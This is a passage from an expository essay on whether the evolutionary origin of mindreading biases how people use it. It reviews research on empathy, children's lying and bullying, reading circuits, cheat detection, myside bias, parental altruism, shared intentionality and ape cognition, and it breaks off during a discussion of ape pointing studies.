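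If Carruthers's theory is correct, we now use mindreading for something very different from its original role, interpreting ourselves, and we do it so smoothly that we rarely notice we are interpreting anything. But its origin still affects the results. We interpret ourselves much as we would a stranger, by looking at what we do and say, and we make the same sorts of mistakes.

### The argument in four premises

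Self-knowledge would be only one extra use. The broader view that mindreading can serve any goal rests on four premises:

1. Mindreading gives an agent beliefs about what others perceive, know, want and intend.
2. Such beliefs do not determine what the agent wants.
3. The agent can draw on these beliefs in pursuing any goal that depends on other people.
4. Past selection affects what the agent does now only through the agent's present structure, meaning the brain and body that selection helped to produce.

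The conclusion is that the origin of mindreading does not restrict the goals it serves.

Suppose a shopkeeper realises a customer wrongly thinks the price of a sofa includes delivery. She can correct him, or she can keep quiet and bill him for delivery later. She has the same belief about his mistake in either case. It is hard to see how the reason her ancestors became good at noticing mistakes could decide which she does.

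The premise that mindreading yields beliefs is most secure for older children and adults, who can say what they think someone believes and reason from it. It is less secure for infants. Some psychologists think infants already keep track of false beliefs. If so, this information affects where they look long before they can use it to answer the Sally-Anne test's question about where someone with a false belief will search, so it is not yet available for just any goal.

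Goals can also affect which beliefs a mindreader forms. Carruthers suggests that we normally settle for a quick first guess about what someone means. We think harder if the evidence for the guess is weak, if another interpretation competes with it, or if a misunderstanding would matter a lot. How much it would matter depends partly on what we want. A shopkeeper who doesn't care whether her customers are confused may never notice when one is. The argument that mindreading can serve any goal assumes that the mindreader already has a belief to use in pursuing her goal, which is only sometimes true.

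### Noticing distress and wanting to help

The shopkeeper may feel nothing about her customer's mistake, but people find it harder to stay indifferent when they realise that someone is in pain. On some accounts, this realisation is enough to make them want to help. If so, some beliefs about other minds at least partly determine what the person holding them wants.

Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, compares several explanations of why people help others in distress. The simplest is emotional contagion. Newborn babies cry when they hear another baby crying, well before they can read minds. Perhaps adults also catch other people's distress, and help in order to stop the unpleasant feeling. Nichols compares this to turning off bad music, which does not require knowing how a stereo works.

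The trouble with this explanation is that people could also just leave. In one experiment, each participant walked past a room in which a man cried out and pretended to have been knocked unconscious by an electric shock. All of them offered to help when he was no longer touching the equipment, and over 90 per cent offered even when he was still touching it and helping might have been dangerous.

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied the choice between helping and leaving more systematically. His participants watched someone who seemed to be receiving painful shocks, and could offer to take over some of the remaining trials. He told some participants that they would have to watch only the first two trials, and others that they would have to watch them all. He also tried to vary how much empathy they felt, for example by telling some that the victim shared their opinions. Participants with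 little empathy were much less likely to help if they could soon stop watching. Those with more empathy helped about as often in either case, so their wish to help did not seem to depend on having to keep watching the victim.

Batson's own explanation was that people help because they imagine how the other person is affected. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of how this might work, we pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, our minds process these much as they would our own, and we end up with a similar feeling. Anyone who vividly imagined another person's distress would then feel some of it too, and so would have a reason to relieve it. For skilled mindreaders, this would cast doubt on the premise that beliefs about others don't determine what we want.

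Nichols thinks that helping takes much less mindreading than this, but also requires something else. To want to help, one must be able to recognise that another person is in distress, an ability he calls *minimal mindreading*. One must also have what he calls a *Concern Mechanism*, which responds to the thought that someone is in distress by producing a feeling that motivates helping. The feeling could be a distinct emotion of sympathy or a sadness brought on by thinking about the other person's sadness. Either can explain Batson's result, since a person who walks away still knows that the victim is suffering.

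Some of Nichols's evidence that concern does not require sophisticated mindreading comes from toddlers. In one study, researchers trained mothers to record how their children reacted when someone was upset, and to pretend to be upset themselves. At 13 to 15 months, the children showed concern in 9 per cent of the real incidents and 8 per cent of the staged ones. By 23 to 25 months, the figures had risen to 25 and 27 per cent. Children of that age are years away from passing the standard false-belief task, and they are not very good at working out what would help. One 13-month-old boy saw that an adult looked sad and offered the man his own beloved doll. Nichols points out that a child can be trying to comfort someone even if he assumes that everybody likes what he likes.

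Nichols's second source of evidence is research on autistic children. Many of them have trouble with false-belief tasks and with choosing suitable presents for different people. In one experiment, a parent pretended to hit her finger with a toy hammer while showing her child how to use it. Autistic children were less likely than children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children to pay attention to the parent's distress, but they comforted her just as often. In another experiment, autistic children had a normal bodily response to pictures of distressed faces.

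Adults with psychopathy showed roughly the opposite pattern. They did as well as other adults on standard tests of taking another person's perspective. But their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, changed much less in response to signs of distress than to threats. Criminals without psychopathy responded about equally to both.

Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, because each ability can be impaired while the other is more or less intact. It is good evidence that mindreading and concern depend on different mechanisms, and it agrees with what Jones and colleagues found in boys with autism or psychopathic tendencies. The individual findings are less firm than the overall pattern. Few children in any group comforted the parent who had the hammer, so the study could easily have missed a difference between groups. The standard tests may also be too easy to reveal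 subtle problems that psychopathic adults have with reading people.

Some people can recognise distress without being moved by it, so the premise that beliefs do not determine wants still holds. In most people, though, recognising distress is strongly linked to being moved by it. Nichols thinks the Concern Mechanism probably works fast and more or less automatically. He imagines watching his daughter get an injection and trying not to feel concerned, because his concern might frighten her. He expects he would have trouble suppressing it, though he admits his evidence for this is only anecdotal.

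If he is right, most people have a default bias towards using one kind of mindreading kindly. They can override it, as a torturer does, or a nurse who must continue a painful treatment. But the bias need not come from the origin of mindreading. Nichols points out that because concern needs so little mindreading, it may have evolved before our ancestors had any of the more sophisticated kind. If concern began with parents caring for their young, as de Waal suggests, people would still be inclined to comfort a crying child even if mindreading had evolved entirely through rivalry.

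### The same skill in liars, helpers and bullies

The premise that mindreading can serve any social goal is partly about what people can do, and psychologists have tested whether children can use mindreading for some of the less friendly goals.

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied three-year-olds who did not lie in a hiding game, even though they could have won by misleading an adult. The researchers taught some of the children about what people think and know, and others about physical concepts. The children taught about minds began to deceive the adult consistently, and the change lasted for more than a month. Those taught about physical concepts were significantly less likely to lie.

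Because the researchers chose which lessons each child received, the experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between mindreading and lying would be. The children presumably wanted to win from the beginning, and the lessons gave them a way to do it. The same lessons might also have made them better at comforting a friend or explaining a rule, but the game rewarded only deception, so it could not have shown whether they would do those things more readily than lie.

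Children also lie to benefit others. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted a hide-and-seek game so that a lie would benefit someone other than the child who told it, and tested 109 children aged three to five in China. Older children told more of these lies, and the lies were related to how well the children understood false beliefs. This correlation is weaker evidence than the training study, but it suggests that understanding false beliefs can help children be generous as well as compete.

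Lying may depend on some parts of mindreading more than others. The review *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* concludes that any form of dishonesty requires a developed theory of mind, since a liar has to know what the other person already knows and expects. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of nearly four. Children who understood that people can want different things, and that people know only what they have had access to, went on to lie more. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. A child may be able to lie without the full ability that the false-belief task measures, just by realising that an adult who hasn't looked under the cup doesn't know what is there.

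Zhao and colleagues also found the reverse relationship, in which children who lied more made greater progress in understanding how people's beliefs affect their emotions. Perhaps lying gives children practice at thinking about minds. If practice matters, a child who mostly uses mindreading for one purpose might become especially good at it for that purpose. This would look like a default bias, but it would come from the child's own habits rather than from human ancestry.

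Bullying is a more serious example. Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999), in *Social Cognition and Bullying*, gave 193 children aged seven to ten a set of stories that tested their understanding of what characters think and feel. The ringleaders scored higher than the victims, the victims' defenders, and the children who joined in or supported the bullying. This doesn't fit the common stereotype that bullies are clumsy children who don't understand what others feel.

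Ringleaders' high scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can read minds well only in order to cooperate. A ringleader has to know who will join in, what will hurt, and what the teacher is likely to notice. But the study does not show that good mindreading turns children into bullies, because it does not show which came first, and leading a gang may itself be good practice. A ringleader also needs to cooperate with the rest of the gang, so her high score could reflect skill with allies as much as skill with victims.

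Together, these studies are strong evidence that human mindreading is not limited to kind purposes or to hostile ones. They provide almost no evidence about whether it has a default bias toward either, since none of them compared how readily the same children used mindreading to help and to deceive. The studies also concern only humans, so a limit might still exist in other species. Researchers have tested this possibility in apes.

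### What an origin can tell us about the present

The last premise is that past selection affects behaviour only through present structure. This is hard to deny, since our distant ancestors' rivals and partners are no longer here to influence us. If two people had identical brains, bodies and surroundings, we would expect them to use mindreading in the same way, even if their ancestors had evolved it for opposite reasons. Those surroundings may have to include other people, because if Heyes is right that adults teach children much of what they know about minds, some of the past's influence on children comes through their elders rather than their genes.

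The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging something by its origin when what matters is what it is like now. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not to genes. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake that had seized its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves, so its origin in a daydream is no reason to reject it. Similarly, mindreading may have evolved because it helped our ancestors cheat one another, but it does not follow that a friend who notices you are tired intends to cheat you.

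Gould and Vrba were more worried about the opposite mistake, inferring a trait's origin from its present use. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost identical to a male's, and hyenas sniff and lick one another's genitals when they meet. A leading expert on the species inferred that the females' anatomy had evolved for these greetings. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that it was a by-product of high levels of male hormones, which may have evolved because they made females large and dominant. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould later repeated that biologists must keep the causes of a trait's origin separate from its current uses. Likewise, the fact that the three-year-olds use mindreading to deceive as soon as they learn how is not evidence that it evolved for deception.

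But considering a thing's origin is not always a fallacy. A sensible buyer who learns that a second-hand car spent a week under floodwater checks the wiring, because corrosion from the flood could still stop the car. The origin of mindreading could likewise be a reason to look for a particular bias in how people think or what they want.

Many biological traits preserve the effects of past conditions. Buss and colleagues mention the hedgehog, which still rolls into a ball when threatened, even though this does not protect it from cars. They also suggest that people like fatty food because their ancestors needed the calories, a taste that now harms many people where food is plentiful. Pievani and Sanguettoli discuss the giraffe, which has seven neck bones, like almost every mammal, including the narwhal, which hardly seems to have a neck. The number probably became fixed in early mammals, and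 changing it later would have done too much harm. Selection therefore lengthened each bone, although adding bones might have been simpler.

In all these cases the past acts only through present structure, as the premise requires, but it still makes a difference. People can refuse a cake, though it takes most of them some effort, and giraffes evolved long necks that an engineer would have designed differently.

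The conclusion that the origin of mindreading makes no difference at all requires a further premise, that our present structure makes mindreading equally easy, accurate and tempting to use for every goal. None of the four premises supports this. If Nichols is right about the Concern Mechanism, the further premise is false for beliefs about distress, which push most people towards helping before they have decided what to do.

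## How an origin could leave a bias in thought or motivation

If the evolutionary past of mindreading still affects how people use it, something in their brains or bodies must cause that effect. The brain circuits for mindreading might handle some problems better than others because of the problems they first evolved to solve. Or selection might have favoured people who had both the skill and a desire to use it in a particular way, and their descendants might have inherited both.

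Stories of both sorts are easy to make up. To take one seriously, we need to know whether the bias exists, whether the origin explains it better than learning or present incentives do, and whether training or rewards can remove it.

### Old circuits and new letters

Reading provides the clearest case of a bias in the brain's circuits. Heyes uses it as an example of a mental skill that people owe to teaching rather than genes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in their 2007 *neuronal recycling hypothesis* that people who learn to read or do mathematics redeploy circuits that already do something else. As *A cultural side effect* explains, these circuits have to be close enough to the new task, and flexible enough, for learning to redirect them.

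Dehaene, interviewed by Cook in *The Brain and the Written Word*, describes a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, which he calls the "letterbox", that responds to written words and is in the same place in readers of Chinese, Hebrew and English. In people who cannot read, it responds more to pictures of faces and objects. To observe this change, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reviews similar research, in which areas that had responded to pictures of tools or limbs came to respond to words.

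Monkeys and humans tend to treat an object and its left-right mirror image as the same thing, a feature of the old circuits that is unhelpful for reading. Even in infant monkeys, according to *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, some cells in the visual cortex respond alike to a face and its mirror image. This tendency is usually sensible, since a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points, and one research team remarked that telling mirror images apart "has no apparent usefulness to any animal". But a child learning the alphabet has to treat b and d as different letters, and according to *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, people start out processing the two as equivalent.

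Teaching and incentives cannot explain this bias, because adults reward children for telling b from d. Children might instead have learned from objects like cups and shoes that it rarely matters whether something faces left or right. The cells in infant monkeys make an inherited tendency more likely, though even infant monkeys have had some visual experience.

Practice removes much of the bias. *Mirror-image discrimination in the literate brain* reports that literate adults have more trouble recognising mirror images of letters than of other objects, whereas illiterate adults do not. Readers have learned to stop treating a reversed letter as the same letter. The change extends beyond letters, and *A cultural side effect* presents evidence that learning to read interferes with judging the identity of familiar objects. Some people keep traces of the old tendency after many years of reading,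 as Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo (2025) found in *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students*.

People can overcome the bias using different brain regions. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* describes people blind from birth. Like sighted people, they recognise mirror images of objects as the same, though by touch, and learn to distinguish mirror-image letters when they read Braille. But the brain regions that showed signs of distinguishing the letters differed from those that do so in sighted readers.

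The origin of the circuits used in reading has left a default bias that most people can train away. This bias affects how the circuits process shapes but not people's reasons for reading. The letterbox responds to faces before people learn to read, but nobody thinks this makes readers prefer books about faces. If mindreading is similar, circuits that evolved among rivals might cause characteristic mistakes, such as seeing an insult in a clumsy remark, without giving people a hostile purpose.

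In *Neural reuse*, Anderson argues that the brain routinely reuses old circuits. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including vision, emotion, language and reasoning, and found that a typical region was active in nine of the eleven. Language used the most widely scattered regions. Long connections use more energy than short ones, so if any circuit could do any job, we would expect each new skill to use circuits that are close together. Anderson infers that each circuit performs a basic operation that is hard to change, and that a new skill has to use whichever circuits suit it, wherever they are. If he is right, constraints like the one on mirror-image letters are probably common, but so is the freedom to use the same circuit for very different purposes.

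### Detecting cheats

In *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010) look for a social bias, and begin by asking why trading favours with unrelated individuals seems much rarer in nature than helping relatives. In evolutionary models, the two evolve about equally easily, provided that cooperators can find one another and avoid cheats. They think the difference arises because intentions are harder to detect than kinship. A mother can identify her offspring because she is present at the birth, and siblings can recognise each other because they grow up together, but a cheat can pretend to be honest. They suggest that humans became unusually cooperative and unusually good at mindreading in tandem, because each trait made the other more useful.

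If so, people should pay close attention to intentions when someone might be cheating. Barrett and colleagues tested this with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule.

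The correct cards to turn over are A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows anything behind an even number. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students to try Wason's problem got it right. Forty-six per cent chose A and 4, and 33 per cent chose A alone.

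The puzzle is much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other.

| Letters and numbers | Drinkers | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes |
| K | Cola | No |
| 4 | Aged 25 | No |
| 7 | Aged 16 | Yes |

The two puzzles have the same logical form, but *Reason and less* reports that rules like the one about drinking raise accuracy from around 6 to around 80 per cent. One explanation is that such rules trigger a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

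The study that Barrett and colleagues describe used a scenario in which volunteers sorted children into good and bad school districts. A volunteer could cheat by letting a child into a better school than the parents had paid for. The researchers varied three cues to cheating: whether the volunteer stood to benefit, by having a child of her own in the system; whether she was able to cheat, since in some versions code numbers hid the children's identities; and whether she might break the rule deliberately or only by accident. Each cue made participants about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the right cards, and they did best when all three were present.

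Intention affects how carefully people check, even though a mistake breaks the rule just as much as a deliberate act does. A person who cared only about the logic, or only about which children ended up in the wrong school, would check equally carefully in both cases. People seem to be looking for untrustworthy volunteers as well as broken rules, as Barrett and colleagues predicted.

It is less clear that evolution explains this. By adulthood, people have had years of experience with rules and learned that parents, teachers and courts treat accidents more leniently than deliberate offences. *Reason and less* contrasts arbitrary rules with social ones, but familiar rules may also be easier to reason about because people have practised with them. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that a problem's content also affects how well language models reason,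 although these models have no evolutionary ancestors. They learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up a pattern that evolution produced in the writers. Even so, they show that a learner can acquire effects of this general kind without inheriting them.

We also can't tell from the study whether mindreading leans towards rivalry or cooperation. A person who catches a cheat acts against a rival but also protects an arrangement that benefits honest partners. We would learn more by asking the same people to look for volunteers who secretly made sacrifices for other people's children, and seeing whether cues to intention helped them as much. We could also test whether participants could ignore intentions if paid to find every broken rule.

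### Arguing for one's own side

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose that evolution biased reasoning. People find it easier to think of arguments for what they already believe than against it, a tendency psychologists call *myside bias*. Mercier and Sperber suggest that reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge whether to let others persuade them. The bias would be a strange flaw if reasoning had evolved to help individuals discover the truth, but someone trying to win an argument has little use for reasons why she might be wrong.

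If they are right, the bias is also related to mindreading, since a speaker who wants to persuade has to work out what her listener will accept. The bias would make it easier for her to use that knowledge to support her own position than to discover what her listener has noticed and she has missed.

The theory also predicts that people will reason better when others can challenge them, and there is good evidence for this. In a 1998 study by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one in ten students solved an abstract version of Wason's puzzle alone, while about three-quarters of small groups solved it through discussion. People who defend a wrong answer can still recognise a good objection to it, so myside bias does not set a limit on how well people can reason.

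The evolutionary explanation has weaker support than the bias itself. It assumes that persuading others was advantageous, and Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber do not adequately argue for this. Persuasion was clearly not advantageous in some cases, such as when a forager convinced her neighbours that the best berries were in the next valley and then had to share them.

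Present incentives may also be enough to explain the bias. Mercier and Sperber point out that it affects people who are thinking alone but expect to have to defend their opinions. Most of us often have to defend our opinions, and we may have learned to prepare. We could distinguish a learned habit from an inherited bias by testing people who have nothing to defend and a good reason to get the answer right. If they still favoured their first guess, an inherited bias would be more plausible, though it might come from how memory works rather than from argument.

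Teachers of critical thinking try to train people to resist myside bias. In *Interactionism in Critical Thinking Education*, Dacey considers whether they should, given Mercier and Sperber's view that individual biases can help a group reason well. If each member argues hard for a different answer, the group may examine all the answers more thoroughly. Dacey thinks teachers can answer this challenge without treating the solitary thinker as the ideal. The success of group discussion suggests a way to reduce the harm the bias does without first removing it from individuals.

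### Why parents want their children to do well

An inherited motive could more directly affect what people use mindreading for. Parental care is perhaps the best place to look for one. Human children die without care, so selection must have strongly influenced whether parents provide it.

In their book *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson ask what kind of desire makes parents look after their children. A desire is *instrumental* if we have it only because we think that satisfying it will help to satisfy some other desire. A man who wants to take the lift because he wants an espresso from the café downstairs has an instrumental desire to take the lift. A desire is *ultimate* if we want something for its own sake. (This has nothing to do with Mayr's ultimate causes.)

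Sober and Wilson consider two ways selection could have made a parent care for her child. It could have given her an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. Or it could have left her caring ultimately only about her own pleasure and pain, but made her feel good when the child does well and bad when he does badly. They also consider a parent with both kinds of motive. They conclude that selection probably did give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, because such a desire is more reliable than a selfish calculation.

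Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, disagrees, and describes in more detail how each kind of parent would think. Suppose that a baby is hungry. The altruistic parent realises that he needs help and that the best way to help is to feed him. Since she wants to help him, she feeds him. The selfish parent needs a further belief before she will do the same. She might believe that she will feel bad later if she does not help. Or she might already feel bad because the baby is hungry, and believe that feeding him will stop the feeling.

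Sober and Wilson think the selfish parent is less reliable, partly because she might sometimes realise that her baby is hungry without feeling bad about it. Stich replies that many important emotions depend on similar links between a belief and a feeling. Selection could have given us a simple desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us fear. So we cannot rule out that selection also made parental care depend on feelings.

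The selfish parent must also feel strongly enough to put her child ahead of other pleasures, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Sober and Wilson think this would be tricky for selection to arrange. But Stich points out that fear has to be well adjusted too. Someone who meets a tiger must fear the tiger much more than stubbing her toe as she runs away, and selection evidently produced fear that works this way.

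Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both altruistic and selfish motives would be more reliable still, since either motive could make up for the other's failure. Stich agrees that backups are useful, but replies that they have drawbacks and that selection often doesn't produce them. People have no spare heart or liver, for example, though one would help if the first were damaged.

Sober and Wilson's best argument is about how a parent learns from experience. If the selfish parent repeatedly feeds her baby and feels no better, she should conclude that feeding him does not bring relief, and lose interest in doing it. She might also give up because of misleading evidence, or because someone talks her out of it. None of this would weaken the altruistic parent's desire to help, because that desire does not depend on any belief about how helping will make her feel.

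Stich considers this argument powerful, but he thinks the selfish parent could be just as reliable if her belief that helping brings relief were not an ordinary belief. Some of the information that guides our behaviour is very hard to change by reasoning. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, speakers of a language follow grammatical rules that they cannot consciously inspect. A speaker may have a completely mistaken theory of English grammar and still speak good English. Stich calls states of this kind *sub-doxastic*, or below the level of belief. If selection had fixed the idea that helping brings relief in the same way, the parent would keep it however often helping failed to bring relief. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson have not shown that parents are unselfish.

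His reply may not be quite enough. A fixed idea that helping brings relief would keep the selfish parent's desire to help alive, but would not stop her from finding easier ways to feel better, such as going where she cannot hear the baby. Altruistic parents have competing desires too, and Stich mentions the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that they would also need some tricky engineering to make the desire to help usually outweigh the others. Even so, leaving the room would not satisfy an altruistic parent's desire to help the baby.

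The dispute matters less here than in the philosophy of altruism. On either account, selection could have given parents a lasting motive to look after their children, and mindreading would help them act on it. A father who can tell that his daughter is hiding her fear is better able to comfort her. The motive would make him more likely to use that knowledge for her benefit, whether he ultimately cares about her or about his own peace of mind.

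### Motives that people acquire

Helping a stranger is different from caring for one's own child. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, asks whether people might acquire a desire to help others by growing up in a particular society. Some of the best evidence for such a desire comes from Batson's experiments, in which people with strong empathy helped even when they could easily leave. But all his participants were American and nearly all were college students, and research in other areas of psychology has often found such people unusual by world standards.

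Stich describes how a desire that starts as a means to an end can outlive its purpose. In one example, a teenager called Tom runs every day because he wants to make the Olympic team. He later realises he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run for its own sake. In another, Emma is a child who obeys her community's moral rules because she thinks God will punish her for breaking them. As an adult she no longer expects punishment from anyone, but she still wants to obey some of the rules.

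The philosopher Chandra Sripada has suggested that people may even have an evolved mechanism for acquiring such desires. Norms help people to coordinate, so people benefit from following whichever ones prevail locally. We might therefore have evolved a general tendency to pick up local norms and to want to follow them for their own sake. People in a community with norms about helping strangers would come to want to help strangers, while people with the same inherited mechanism in a community with different norms would acquire different desires.

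This makes it harder to recognise an inherited motive. A desire that persists after its rewards have gone may come from upbringing, as Emma's does, rather than from evolution. To tell inherited desires from learned ones, we would need to compare people who grew up with different norms. Stich allows that a parent's desire for her own child's welfare may be "hardwired" even if the desire to help other people comes from local norms.

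### Concern for the near and familiar

Some researchers, including de Waal, think that parental care has also influenced how people feel about those who are not their children. De Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed in 2002 that when we see someone in a certain state, our brains automatically activate our own representations of that state, more strongly if the person is familiar or similar to us. The psychologists Jean Decety and Jason Cowell, who also connect concern for others with parental care, warned in 2014 that empathy can make moral decisions less fair because it favours relatives, friends and members of one's own group.

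Empathy can make people partial. In one of Batson's experiments, participants asked to imagine the feelings of a seriously ill girl were more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim to treatment. The girl was a stranger to them, so the bias seems to depend partly on whose feelings people are attending to. Even if it began between parents and children, a brief instruction can now direct it towards a stranger.

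Experience can redirect concern in other animals too. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and colleagues found that rats would open a door to free a trapped stranger of their own strain, but usually not one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats that had lived with a companion from the other strain also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised only with the other strain did not free strangers of their own strain. Evolution may explain why familiarity matters to rats, but each rat's experience determined which strain seemed familiar.

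The same could be true of people, though it would be hard to separate the effects of ancient parental care from those of everyday life. We know our friends better than we know strangers, so we can more easily tell when friends are upset and what would help. Friends are also more likely to return a favour. This would make us use mindreading more kindly with people close to us, even without the evolved connection between distress and concern that Nichols proposes.

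### Wanting to share

Parental care gives people a reason to use mindreading for someone else's benefit. A desire to share thoughts and experiences could change which kinds of mindreading they do. In 2005, the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter and several colleagues proposed that human children develop along two lines that come together at around their first birthday. The first, which humans have in common with other apes, is learning to understand what others see and intend. The second, which is unique to humans, is developing the skill and the motive to share goals, attention and experiences with others. Psychologists call this combination *shared intentionality*.

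Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, like Moll and Tomasello, trace the older abilities mainly to competition. In their view, the later motive did not replace these abilities but gave people new ways to use them:

| What apes do | What the motive to share adds |
|---|---|
| Follow another's gaze | Attend to something together, with both aware that they are doing so |
| Gesture to get what they want | Inform others and share experiences |
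| Act in a group, each with its own goal | Work towards a shared goal |
| Pick up information by watching others | Learn from deliberate teaching |

Infants' gestures are the most striking evidence for this motive. By 12 months, infants point at interesting things, apparently just to share their interest with someone. They also point to show adults things they don't know about, even when the infants gain nothing by it. Apes that live with humans learn to point at food and tools they want people to fetch, but Tomasello and Carpenter report that these apes do not point to share an interest or to be helpful. Slightly older children also seem to enjoy cooperation for its own sake. After working with an adult to get a toy out of an apparatus, they often put it back to start again.

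Human infants differ greatly from apes, but they could have learned some of the difference. A one-year-old has spent months playing with adults who smile and talk to her when she points at things, and their attention is itself a reward. Upbringing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because three chimpanzees raised by humans showed almost no sign of trying to share attention, though their upbringing may not have been as rich in shared games as a child's. The apes that learned to point are better evidence about the effect of rewards. People could encourage them to point by fetching what they wanted, but apparently this did not make them want to inform anyone.

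A desire to share does not keep people from using mindreading selfishly. Ding and colleagues studied three-year-olds who had presumably been sharing their interests with adults for two years. The children soon learned to deceive an adult to win a game. The desire to share therefore seems to bias how people use mindreading by default, without limiting what they can use it for.

The motive may also affect how well someone can read minds. If an adult and a 14-month-old are playing a game of finding hidden toys and the adult points at a bucket, the infant infers that the toy is in it. Chimpanzees and other apes usually fail to make this inference about hidden food, although they are very good at following a person's gaze. Tomasello and Carpenter suggest that apes see that the person is indicating the bucket but do not understand that she is trying to help.

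If that is right, the apes lack some understanding as well as a desire. This fits Planer's objection that a new motive would not have been enough to produce shared attention. It also suggests that motives and capacities are harder to separate in development than in principle. An animal that never wants to inform others may have little chance to learn what informing is, and so may not recognise it when others do it. An experiment with a helpful human partner could then make apes look worse at mindreading than they are.

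## Tests of context-bound mindreading in apes and domesticated animals

Tomasello and Carpenter suggest that apes that fail to use a helpful person's pointing may have trouble only with that kind of help, but some researchers have suspected a wider weakness. According to the *competitive cognition hypothesis*, chimpanzees understand other minds better when they compete than when they cooperate, because their social lives are mainly competitive. In the strong version of the hypothesis, chimpanzees can mindread only against rivals, while in a weaker version they have a default bias towards mindreading in competition.

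Comparing how well apes read the minds of rivals and partners is an unusually direct test of whether the origin of mindreading still matters. But even if apes do worse with partners, the origin may not be the cause, because an ape that has spent its life competing for food could have learned to watch its rivals closely.

### Reaching and pointing

Through the 1980s and 1990s, researchers mostly tested apes with helpful humans, and the apes did poorly even after long training. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had low-ranking chimpanzees compete with dominant ones for food, some of it behind barriers that blocked the dominant's view. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the food the dominant could not see. In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006) reported that chimpanzees sometimes actively conceal things from a human rival.

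But competition does not always bring out the ability. When Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) repeated the food contest in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, the low-ranking animals again got more of the hidden food, but the researchers could not reproduce the finding that they chose it. Perhaps the dominant animals had taken the rest. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello reported a negative result for hearing in *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear in a competitive situation*. According to Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test*, chimpanzees had consistently failed both cooperative and competitive false-belief tests.

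Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, compared cooperative and competitive settings directly. In one task, food was hidden in one of two containers. The chimpanzees did no better than chance when a helper pointed at the right container. The same chimpanzees knew where to look when a rival tried and failed to reach it, even though both gestures involved an arm stretched out towards the food.

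*Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives* (Herrmann and Tomasello, 2006) shows that much else differed between the two conditions. Only the helper looked back and forth between the chimpanzee and the container. More importantly, the rival was not communicating, so a chimpanzee only had to see that he wanted what was in the container and infer that it was good. To learn from the helper, the chimpanzee had to understand that he was telling it something for its benefit. The cooperative problem was therefore probably harder, and probably also less familiar, since as far as anyone knows chimpanzees do not naturally point out food for one another.

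The chimpanzees also did better under competition in Hare and Tomasello's other task, which required them to tell locations apart. Competition may therefore have made them try harder in general, rather than improving their mindreading.

Herrmann and Tomasello tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos in a version in which both people communicated. One experimenter let the ape take some food, then pointed at the right cup and said "Look here". Another pulled food away from the ape, then held out her palm towards the right cup and firmly told the ape not to take it. The apes found the food in 69 per cent of trials after the prohibition. After the friendly point they found it in 56 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

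Apes can learn something from a gesture aimed at them, at least when the person making it wants to keep them away. But 18-month-old children showed the same pattern as the apes, and children did better with the friendly point only at 24 months. If a competitive past explains the apes' results, the toddlers' results still need explaining. Toddlers may rely on older, ape-like abilities until the distinctively human ones develop, or a prohibition may just be easier to interpret. The procedure must also matter, because 14-month-old infants had understood a helpful point in the hiding game that Tomasello and Carpenter describe.

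Hare later obtained the opposite result. *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos at African sanctuaries. The experimenter put a piece of banana on each side of a table and pointed at one. For half the apes, he acted as a helper and let them have only the piece he pointed at. For the rest, he acted as a competitor and let them have only the other piece. The apes chose correctly 69 per cent of the time with the helper and 42 per cent with the competitor, which is worse than guessing.

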